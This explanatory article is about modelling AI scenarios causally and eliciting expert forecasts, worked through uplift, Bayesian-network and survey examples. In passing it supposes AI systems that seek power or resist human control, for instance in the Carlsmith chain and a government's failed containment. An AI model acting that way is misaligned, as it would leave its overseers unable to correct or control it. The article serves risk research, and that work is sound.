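# Combining expert forecasts and observed data as inputs to causal models of AI scenarios

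## Causal models of AI scenarios and the inputs they need

A causal model describes how a set of quantities influence one another, so that anyone can change one quantity and calculate the effect on the others. Researchers build such models to estimate the likelihood, timing or consequences of AI scenarios, such as the automation of programming or a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The numbers that a model takes as given are its inputs. Some inputs are measured, such as how well AI systems perform on coding tests. Others come from experts because nobody has yet observed what the model needs to include. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into scenario building, which lays out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They hold that real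 trade-offs require estimates, and that estimates made without a scenario leave out parts of the risk.

### What a causal model adds

Forecasters often do without a causal model and simply extend a curve fitted to a quantity's past values. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula did not include births, deaths or food supply, so a change in family size could not alter the predicted date.

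Modern curve fits are checked more thoroughly. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, fits several curves to four measures of AI capability and tests each curve on data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This is good evidence about the pace of progress, but a policymaker can't use it to work out how a government cap on the supply of chips would change that pace, because the curves have no term for chips.

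A narrative scenario includes causes, but it follows only one path. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how AI might progress through the end of 2027, with enough numbers to check later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities in the story had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But a reader cannot tell from the story how probable its path was, or how much of the ending would still hold if an early event did not happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writing on catastrophic AI risk has the same problem, because there are still few methods for assigning probabilities to its increasingly sophisticated scenarios.

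A causal model keeps the story's causes and assigns numbers to them. This requires more assumptions, since every influence in the model is a claim that may be false. AI researchers have used three main forms of causal model.

### A chain of conditional probabilities

The simplest form multiplies probabilities along a path. If a catastrophe requires steps A, B and C, then

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

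Each factor after the first is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The best-known AI example comes from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the report's argument into an interactive calculation, in which the user supplies six probabilities for events before some date, such as 2070. The steps are that AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic position are feasible, that people have incentives to build them, that making them safe is difficult, that they do damage once deployed, that the human response fails, and that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed.

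The answers entered in the article's demonstration multiply to 0.37%. The median among the reviewers whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had asked to assess Carlsmith's report is 9.15%, and a curve fitted to their spread puts about a tenth of experts above 17%. Some of that spread arises because multiplication turns modest differences at each step into a large difference in the result. Six factors of 0.7 multiply to 12%, and six factors of 0.9 to 53%. A few reviewers left steps blank because they were reluctant to accept the breakdown itself. Their objection was reasonable, because a chain covers only one route to the outcome and the product leaves out the probability of every other route. Engineers solve part of this problem with event trees, in which each step branches into success and failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 reactor safety study was the first large application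 of event trees.

### A Bayesian network

A Bayesian network consists of quantities connected by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same quantity. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. An AI system has a 40% chance of being highly capable. Its developer gives it strong safeguards with probability 80% if it is highly capable and 20% if it is not. The chance of a serious incident within a year depends on both:

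| Highly capable? | Strong safeguards? | Chance of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 1% |
| No | No | 4% |

Weighting the four rows by how often they occur gives a 5.2% overall chance of an incident. If a regulator imposed strong safeguards on every system, the rate would be 2.6%, and with weak safeguards everywhere it would be 10.4%. The observed rates differ much less, at 3.9% for systems with strong safeguards and 6.3% for those with weak ones, because developers in this example put their best safeguards on their most dangerous systems. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, also developed the do-calculus, a method for calculating the effects of interventions from such diagrams. As Jackson and colleagues observe, networks also let a modeller revise estimates as test results and incident reports come in.

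*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for unprecedented events partly because they do not require a history of catastrophes. The modeller instead describes the conditions that would lead to one. But someone still has to supply a probability for every combination of causes, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A yes-or-no quantity with two yes-or-no causes needs four entries, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Published networks, including the one in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that estimates losses from AI-assisted attacks, therefore make strong simplifying assumptions.

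### A simulation with feedback

Neither form, in its simplest version, includes feedback loops, but some AI scenarios are mainly about them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop that worries forecasters most, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

System dynamics is a modelling tradition for processes of this kind. Modellers usually begin with a causal-loop diagram, which shows quantities, the arrows between them and the loops that the arrows form. *SDGym* (2023) defines a loop as reinforcing if it amplifies a change and balancing if it counteracts one. This diagram has no numbers, so the modeller redraws it as a stock-and-flow diagram to add them. A stock is an amount that accumulates, such as the chips in a company's data centres, and a flow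 is the rate at which a stock rises or falls. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) describes this second diagram as the bridge to simulation, since the modeller must define exactly what accumulates and how. A computer can then add the flows to the stocks at each time step.

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* includes a small model in which a capacity reinforces itself and a limiter grows in response to the gap between the two. The outcome depends on the ratio of the rate at which the gap turns into new limits to the rate at which capacity accelerates. Capacity grows exponentially if the ratio is below 1, grows linearly if it is exactly 1, and levels off if it is above 1. In one pair of equations that behaves this way, capacity grows at *a* times the gap and the limiter grows at *b* times the gap. The gap then changes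 at (*a* − *b*) times its own size, so it widens when *a* is larger and closes when *b* is larger. The starting values affect only the dates and the final level.

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that exact numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. The modellers behind the pause project reply that writing numbers down exposed assumptions they had never examined. This is a fair defence of building a model, but it is less reassuring to a reader who sees only the output graph, particularly as the team had not yet systematically varied the parameters to see whether the results held.

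Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the research loop more formally. Their stock is algorithmic efficiency, A, which is high when reaching a given level of capability takes little training compute. The flow into it is the rate of algorithmic improvement. Each arrow carries an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Efficiency affects further improvement directly, since past discoveries may make new ones harder or easier to find, and also indirectly, through AI capabilities. To find the strength of the feedback, multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the loops together:

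total = (A to improvement) + (A to capabilities) × (capabilities to improvement)

If the total exceeds 1, the growth rate of A rises as A grows, even with human labour and computing power held fixed. If it is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. With invented values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.92. Raising the last value to 0.8 increases the total to 1.06.

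The paper's rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model one score computed from many benchmarks. The loop would sustain itself if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the authors see signs that this figure is rising.

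The choice of stocks is open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that reduce research ability to a single number, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could out-research Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from its output per unit of computing power on those tasks.

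### Probability and updating

An input may be a single number but is more often a probability distribution, which assigns probability to the values a quantity might take. The median is the value with half of the probability on each side. An interval is a range that contains a stated share of the probability.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder, defined as AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, and his 10th and 90th percentiles are January 2027 and April 2030. Eli Lifland's median is January 2030, and his 90th percentile is October 2070. Their medians are about two years apart but their 90th percentiles are about forty years apart, which is a good reason to give a causal model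 the whole distributions rather than only the medians.

Beliefs also change with evidence. The prior is the belief before the data arrive, and the likelihood is the probability of those data under each possible value of the quantity. The posterior is the belief afterwards, which Bayes' rule makes proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In the invented network above, the prior for a highly capable system was 40%. Suppose an incident occurs, and its likelihood is 8% if the system is highly capable and 3.4% if it is not. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.032 and 0.60 × 0.034 = 0.0204. The posterior for a highly capable system is the first product divided by the sum of the two, which is 61%.

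### Why the inputs need both experts and data

Experts can give a probability for an event that has never happened and so appears in no dataset, such as a government's failure to contain an AI system that resists control. But their answers can differ widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes it as common for one expert on AI risk to say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

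Observed data can narrow the gap where it exists, but it seldom measures the input itself. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace the model's output. A score on a hacking test leaves out who would attack, which targets they would choose and how the harm would come about. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines measurements of an AI's capability with expert judgment about what that capability would lead to in the world. It assigns each parameter an indicator, a measured quantity that bears on it, and then asks experts to estimate the parameter's value at each level of the indicator, with a confidence interval for each estimate.

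Even quantities that are observable in principle may lack good data. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency across the whole process of building a model, two of which are 3.5-fold and tenfold. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI models to do research. Tadepalli adds that the field has no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research. Modellers therefore need judgement for measured inputs too, to choose what to measure and whose estimate to believe.

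### The uplift model

The August update from the AI Futures Project includes a model with three inputs, small enough to work by hand, and it serves as the running example in what follows. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a stated kind of work, here coding at a leading AI company. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. Let *u* be present uplift, *d* the doubling time of (uplift − 1), and *U* the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder. After *t* months, (uplift − 1) equals (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *U* − 1 and solving for *t* gives

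t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are *u* = 2, *d* = 5 months and *U* = 20. The ratio is 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21.2 months, so uplift would rise from 2 in mid-August 2026 to 20 in May 2028. It would reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty.

All three inputs mix judgement with data, in different proportions:

- **Present uplift, 2.** Kokotajlo chose a value between a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found 1.04 to 1.2 and which METR considers biased downward, and an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic with an average of 4.
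- **Doubling time, 5 months.** Anthropic's staff surveys imply about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened this in deference to two researchers who sense slower growth.
- **Uplift at the milestone, 20.** Nobody has observed an Automated Coder, so the figure starts from the 32 that the group's much larger AI Futures Model gives in its median case, which the authors lowered by judgement because that model ignores less efficient ways of using AI to code.

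This is about as simple as a causal model can be. It has a single stock that grows at a constant proportional rate, and the formula leaves out whatever drives that rate. Still, each input has a meaning independent of the curve, so an expert can estimate it and a researcher can look for data on it. A cap on chips would affect the result by changing *d*.

The May 2028 date comes from three medians and assumes that doubling is steady and that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's overall median of November 2027 is six months earlier because it also draws on the full model and other evidence. The group has updated its view since the August values. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a more advanced milestone, AI that could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately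 slowed development.

Building and using a model of this kind involves the following steps, roughly in this order:

1. Define each input so that it matches one influence in the model.
2. Question experts and combine their answers.
3. Turn measurements into values the model can use.
4. Combine judgement and data where both bear on the same quantity.
5. Run the model over the whole range of its inputs.
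6. Find out which inputs decide the result.
7. Revise the inputs as evidence arrives, and check old ones against what happened.

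## Defining each input so that it matches a causal link

Every arrow in a causal model is a claim that changing one quantity changes another by some amount, and its input should measure that amount. Modellers often use a published number that measures something slightly different, such as the same milestone under other conditions. The resulting estimate can be wrong by decades or get the direction of the effect wrong. Modellers can catch most of these mismatches by writing down exactly what each input means before they question experts or collect data.

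### The register of inputs

The inputs are the parts of a scenario that could turn out differently and would change the ending. In a scenario where AI speeds up coding, an accident follows and the government reacts too late, they include at least the size of the speed-up, the chance of an accident at a given level of capability, and the number of months the government takes to respond. Each input needs a definition strict enough that two people with opposite views of AI would later agree on its value. For example, "the US unemployment rate in December 2030" is strict enough, unlike "AI is transformative by 2030".

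A register is a table with one row for each input. For the uplift model it might look like this:

| Input | Definition and unit | Date | Conditions | Source | Link it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | Factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding at a leading AI company (no unit) | Mid-August 2026 | Compared with the same work done without AI | Both: a METR study and an Anthropic survey, weighed by judgement | Starting level of uplift |
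| *d* | Time for (uplift − 1) to double, in months | August 2026 until the milestone | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Both: Anthropic surveys, adjusted by judgement | Growth of uplift |
| *U* | Uplift at which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (no unit) | The day the milestone arrives | Same kind of work and same comparison as *u* | Experts: a larger model's output, lowered by judgement | From uplift to the Automated Coder |

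*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries in which assessors record the evidence and reasoning behind every estimate. The paper explains that such records matter because a safety evaluation rests on assumptions about how a system and its safeguards behave, and the whole evaluation may be invalid if those assumptions fail. Developers seldom write the assumptions down, so outsiders cannot check how far a safety claim extends.

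The definition column is most useful when a new number appears. By November 2026 METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That figure covers all AI progress at one company, while *u* covers only coding. If researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, coding could be several times faster while overall progress is only 1.7 times faster. Entering 1.7 as a new value of *u* would therefore be a mistake, and would lengthen the wait for an Automated Coder from 21.2 months to 23.8.

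Definitions can also be too narrow for the causal link. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute correctly did not count this as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models. But if a causal model links government restrictions to the number of people who can misuse an AI system, its input should include orders like this one, which the 50% forecast leaves out.

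The conditions column also keeps modelers from overlooking what a forecast assumes. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. If governments might impose a pause in the scenario being modeled, the model needs another input for the probability and length of the pause, because with this forecast alone it would treat a pause as impossible.

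### How far to break a scenario down

A quantity is worth splitting if different evidence bears on its parts, or if a policy would change one part but not the others. Losses from AI-assisted fraud, for example, can be split into the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the loss from each success. A bank's warning to its customers would mainly change the share that succeed. If nobody knows more about the parts than about the whole, splitting only adds numbers to guess.

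Engineers can take this further than AI modellers can. To assess a power grid, they list the generators, transformers and breakers, and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern neural network cannot be divided into components of this kind. Their framework instead breaks the route from a capability to harm in society into steps. Where history offers little guidance, they ask assessors for coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities. This is sensible, but the uncertainty grows quickly when the estimates are multiplied. If each of five factors could lie anywhere within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere within a 100,000-fold range, so the result of a long chain may be too wide to be of much use to a policymaker.

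Breaking a scenario down too far also makes two errors more likely, and both usually make the outcome look less probable than it is.

One mistake is leaving out routes to an outcome. Detail makes a step easier to picture but also narrower. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a network by tricking an employee, a 20% chance through unpatched software and a 10% chance with an insider's help, and that at most one of these happens. The attacker's overall chance of access is 60%. A chain that begins "the attacker tricks an employee" starts from 30%, which halves every later result even if every number in the chain is correct. A complete list of routes is especially hard to draw up for AI because, as Wisakanto and colleagues note, an AI system can fail in ways that no standard diagram of event sequences contains. The register should therefore have a row for all other routes, with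 an estimate in it even if that is little more than a guess, because leaving the row empty treats their probability as zero.

The other error is to estimate the probability of a later step without assuming that the earlier ones happened. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of causing a first accident. If it does, the chance of a second, larger accident is 80%, because the first shows that the safeguards are poor. If it does not, the chance of a large accident is only 10%. The probability of both accidents is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. An expert who forgets the condition would give the overall chance of a large accident, which is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. The estimate for both accidents would then be 0.3 × 0.31, or about 9% instead of 24%.

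The error grows with the number of steps. Five steps that each have a probability of 0.8, given the earlier steps, multiply to 33%. If the expert instead pictures the ordinary world at each step and says 0.5, they multiply to 3%. Carlsmith's six-step argument, described earlier, is vulnerable to this error. Its fifth step is that the human response fails, and people may respond to AI systems that are already doing damage at scale very differently from how they would expect to today.

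The modeller can catch both errors by asking the same experts for the probability of the final outcome directly and comparing it with the product. If the chain gives 3% and the direct answer is 12%, either the chain is missing something or the direct answer was careless. The modeller cannot tell which from the comparison alone, but can see where to ask more questions. It also helps to ask for the probability of each step with and without the step before it, because an expert who gives the same answer twice either believes the steps are unrelated or has ignored the condition.

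### How wording changes an answer

Even when a question is carefully worded, respondents may answer a different one. The best-documented AI example comes from the surveys that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. The project collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied.

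The survey includes two milestones for when machines can replace human work. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also take over every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

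Portfolio reports that the researchers' 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors had found the same pattern in the 2023 round, with dates of 2047 and 2116, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

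The survey team does not know the cause, but it has suspects. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the team's list:

- Only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption.
- Respondents to the occupation question first consider several specific jobs, which may change what they expect overall.
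- People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may answer when employers will adopt the machines, although the question is about when the machines could exist.

The questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used in an earlier round makes the second of these plausible. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The questionnaire also included a reminder to consider feasibility, not adoption, so if respondents did confuse the two, they did so despite the reminder.

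Wording does not always matter this much. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. A modeller would notice that difference, but unlike a 56-year gap, it would rarely overturn a conclusion.

The date a modeller should use depends on the causal link. The task date assumes no major disruption to science, so it suits a model that calculates wars, pauses and recessions separately. Respondents to the occupation question may already have allowed for such disruptions, so a model that added them again could count them twice. Neither date is enough for a link from automation to unemployment, because both concern what machines could do, and people lose jobs only when employers use the machines. Neither date can replace the Automated Coder milestone, because that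 milestone concerns one kind of work at one kind of company.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges answers to the 2023 survey's task and occupation questions into one estimate. According to the paper, other people had reported the task dates far more widely than the occupation dates, and a merged figure makes such selective quotation harder. This is a good reason to merge the answers for a headline figure but a weaker one for a causal model, because if respondents had two different events in mind, the merged distribution describes neither. Running the model once with each date is more informative because it shows whether the difference between them affects the conclusion.

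### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

An input can be precisely defined and correctly measured and still be the wrong number for its causal link. In the previous section's invented network, developers put their best safeguards on their most dangerous systems, which made safeguards look less effective than they were. The same pattern can make a helpful policy look harmful.

Here is another invented example. Warning signs of dangerous AI appear with probability 30%. If they appear, a government introduces strict regulation with probability 80%, and if they do not, with probability 20%. The chance of serious harm depends on both:

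| Warning signs? | Strict regulation? | How often this happens | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 6% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 14% | 1% |
| No | No | 56% | 2% |

Regulation halves the risk whether or not there are warning signs. Suppose a perfectly informed forecaster is asked for the probability of harm if the government regulates. Regulation happens in 38% of cases, and harm and regulation occur together in 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.01 = 4.94% of cases, so the forecaster would answer 4.94 / 38 = 13%. The same calculation for the cases without regulation gives 5.7%.

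Both forecasts are correct, and a bettor should use them. But a modeller who put them on an arrow from regulation to harm would conclude that regulation more than doubles the risk. The forecaster has treated regulation as evidence that there were warning signs. The forecaster's probability of warning signs rises from 30% to 63% on learning that the government has regulated, and falls to 10% on learning that it hasn't.

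Imposing regulation gives no such news, so the probability of warning signs stays at 30%:

P(harm if regulation is imposed) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 6.7%

P(harm if regulation is prevented) = 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 13.4%

These are the numbers to use for the arrow. They differ from the forecasts only in the weight given to warning signs, which here are a common cause, meaning that they affect both the condition and the outcome. Greater forecasting skill cannot remove the problem, because the forecaster has correctly answered the question asked.

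### Questions that do supply the causal effect

The most direct remedy is to include the common cause in the question. The modeller asks for the risk in all four rows of the table, rather than just with and without regulation, asks separately for the probability of warning signs, and then does the averaging shown above. This works only if the list of common causes is complete. A public mood that makes both regulation and careful engineering more likely would distort the answers again unless the modeller included it too. The modeller can also condition on too much. If regulation works by making companies release fewer systems, asking for the risk at a fixed number of releases hides the effect the modeller wants to find.

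Alternatively, the modeller can ask about a hypothetical intervention, such as "If a court brought strict rules into force on 1 January 2028 for reasons unrelated to any warning signs, what would be the probability of serious harm by the end of 2030?" This takes one question instead of five, and the forecaster can allow for common causes that the modeller never thought of. But the court ruling will almost certainly never happen, so nobody can score the answer. Some forecasters will also still treat the rules as evidence that warning signs have appeared. The interviewer can check for this by asking for the probability of warning signs under the same supposition. If a forecaster who normally says 30% now says 60%, their answer about harm is an ordinary conditional forecast.

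A third option is to condition the forecast on an event decided by chance. If a coin toss decided whether the government regulated, regulation would carry no information about warning signs, and the conditional forecast would equal the causal effect. Real votes are sometimes close to this, as when a bill passes or fails by one vote because a member was ill. A modeller can ask forecasters for the probability of harm if the bill passes this way and if it fails this way. If either happens, the modeller can later compare that forecast with the outcome.

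The answers apply to the circumstances in which votes are close, which may be unusual. If the chance of warning signs were 50% in those circumstances, the risks in the example would be 10.5% with regulation and 21% without. Regulation would still halve the risk, but neither figure would be right for circumstances in general. For smaller questions, real randomisation is practical. A company that randomly chose which coding tasks its engineers did with AI could measure the speed-up on those tasks without asking anyone for an opinion.

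### Risks under stated scenarios of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has the largest current set of conditional forecasts about AI risk among the sources discussed here. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), it regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In the May and June 2026 survey, the institute described possible states of AI in 2030 and asked respondents to estimate the risks under each. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

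One set of questions concerned a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Another asked for yearly losses from cybercrime as reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median experts' answers were:

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
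| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute summarises the catastrophe answers as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which holds for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The institute claims only that the scenarios partially identify the additional risk from rapid progress, and that caution is justified. A world with rapid progress probably also has more investment, fiercer competition between companies and perhaps weaker regulation, and each of these could raise the risk by itself. The fivefold difference includes all of them, so a government cannot use it to estimate how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk if everything else stayed the same.

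For example, the experts expected cybercrime losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if AI progress turned out to be rapid by 2030. Events between 2027 and 2030 cannot cause losses in 2026. Part of the $6 billion may come from faster progress during 2026, but part probably reflects an inference that if AI is superhuman by 2030, it was probably already more useful to criminals in 2026 than it appeared.

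The catastrophe forecast for 2030 has a similar problem. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity in 2028 would probably disrupt AI research and make rapid progress by 2030 less likely, so the outcome can affect the condition as well as the other way around. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are less affected because most of the period they cover comes after the date that defines the scenario.

A modeller can still use these answers in an event tree whose first branch is the state of AI in 2030, provided that the tree is used only to predict and not to compare policies. The tree needs a probability for each scenario, including the states between slow and rapid. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, which is different from the probability of that scenario. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*,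 the panel's launch announcement, the institute's report had presented the result, 23%, as the probability of the rapid scenario by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after criticism.

The two quantities can differ widely. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23%, and so does one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. If the tree takes the rapid branch when most of the panel agrees that AI has reached the rapid scenario, the first forecaster's probability for that branch is zero and the second's is 23%.

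### Conditional trees and the choice of questions

LEAP takes its scenarios as given. In separate work on "conditional trees", the institute tries to find out which conditions are worth asking about. It starts with an outcome too distant to check soon, such as a catastrophe by 2100. Experts propose nearer events that would change their minds about that outcome. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each event, and the probability of the distant outcome if the event does or does not happen. The best questions are those whose answers would change the forecast most.

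A simple way to rank them is by the average size of the change:

expected change = P(yes) × |forecast if yes − forecast now| + P(no) × |forecast if no − forecast now|

In the regulation example, the forecast of harm before any news is 8.46%. It would rise to 24% if warning signs appeared and fall to 1.8% if they did not, so the expected change is 9.3 percentage points. The expected change from learning whether the government had regulated is only 3.5 points. A team with time to follow one question should therefore follow the warning signs. By this measure, dramatic events can make poor questions. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 60%, the expected change is only about 1 point, because the answer will nearly always be no.

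These rankings help a modeller decide which indicators to track and where more research would be useful. Forecasters can also score their predictions of the nearer events within a few years, long before the outcome in 2100 is known. But a conditional tree has the same limitation as the conditional forecasts in it, so an event can rank high without being a cause. For example, if a newspaper reliably reported every warning sign, its reports would score as well as the signs themselves, but closing the newspaper would not prevent any harm.

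## Obtaining and combining estimates from experts

The doubling time *d* in the uplift model is based largely on one person's judgement. A modeller who wants a broader basis has to ask several experts and decide what to do when they disagree.

Overconfidence and group pressure commonly distort expert estimates. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyses 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in which experts also answered test questions that the analysts could check. Colson and Cooke report elsewhere that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate, meaning that the true answers fell inside their ranges about as often as they had claimed. In a group, people who hear a senior colleague's estimate tend to move towards it, which makes the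 panel look more certain than its members' knowledge justifies.

### How an elicitation runs

The modeller first looks for people who know the evidence behind one input. For *d*, that could include engineers who use AI at a leading company and economists who study productivity from outside. The engineers have seen more, but they may have an interest in believing that progress is fast. Variety among the experts matters more than how many there are, because ten experts who all rely on the same survey add little to what one could say. The panels that Colson and Cooke analysed had between 4 and 21 members. Some teams also use language models as simulated experts.

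The interviewer then briefs the experts, giving each one the same definition of the input and the same summary of the evidence, and has them practise on a question or two. The interviewer also explains quantiles. An expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below their 5% quantile and a 5% chance that it is above their 95% quantile.

It is usually better to ask experts for their lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), each expert privately gave the facilitator a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate of the price change for each type of food under a stated scenario. The researchers made clear that the best estimate did not have to be halfway between the other two. An expert on *d* might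 say 2.5 months, 10 months and then 5 months, because progress has more room to be slower than expected than to be faster.

The interviewer can then test the limits by asking, "Suppose doubling turned out to take 14 months. What happened?" An expert who immediately thinks of two good explanations has probably set the upper limit too low.

The experts should see one another's estimates, preferably without names, only after everyone has answered privately. They should then discuss their reasons. The person who said 12 months may have been thinking of ordinary software companies, in which case the disagreement was about the definition. After the discussion, everyone revises in private. Convergence is welcome if people have corrected a misunderstanding or learned a fact, but if they have only moved towards the middle, the panel has become more confident without any new information.

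The modeller also records the reason for each estimate. If three experts based their values of *d* on the same Anthropic survey and Anthropic later corrects it, the modeller can tell which estimates need revising.

### Four protocols

Established protocols arrange these steps differently. The Delphi method uses repeated anonymous questionnaires. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and SHELF stands for "Sheffield Elicitation Framework". Roger Cooke's classical model scores experts on test questions.

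| Protocol | Group pressure | Overconfidence | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts stay anonymous while they exchange answers and reasons | No direct check, though other people's reasons may lead an expert to widen a range | Mean or median of the last round |
| IDEA | Experts discuss openly but estimate privately before and after | Experts state how sure they are that the truth lies in their range | Usually an average with equal weights |
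| SHELF | A facilitator keeps dominant members in check | The facilitator trains experts, asks for limits first and shows what the fitted curve implies | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Classical model | Experts usually do not see one another's answers | Test questions measure it, and poor scorers lose weight | Average weighted by performance |

IDEA's question about confidence lets the analyst convert all the experts' ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a range for *d* of 3 to 8 months around a best guess of 5, and is 70% sure of it. To approximate a 90% range, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by 90/70, which gives 2.4 to 8.9 months. If the expert is overconfident, the rescaled range will still be too narrow.

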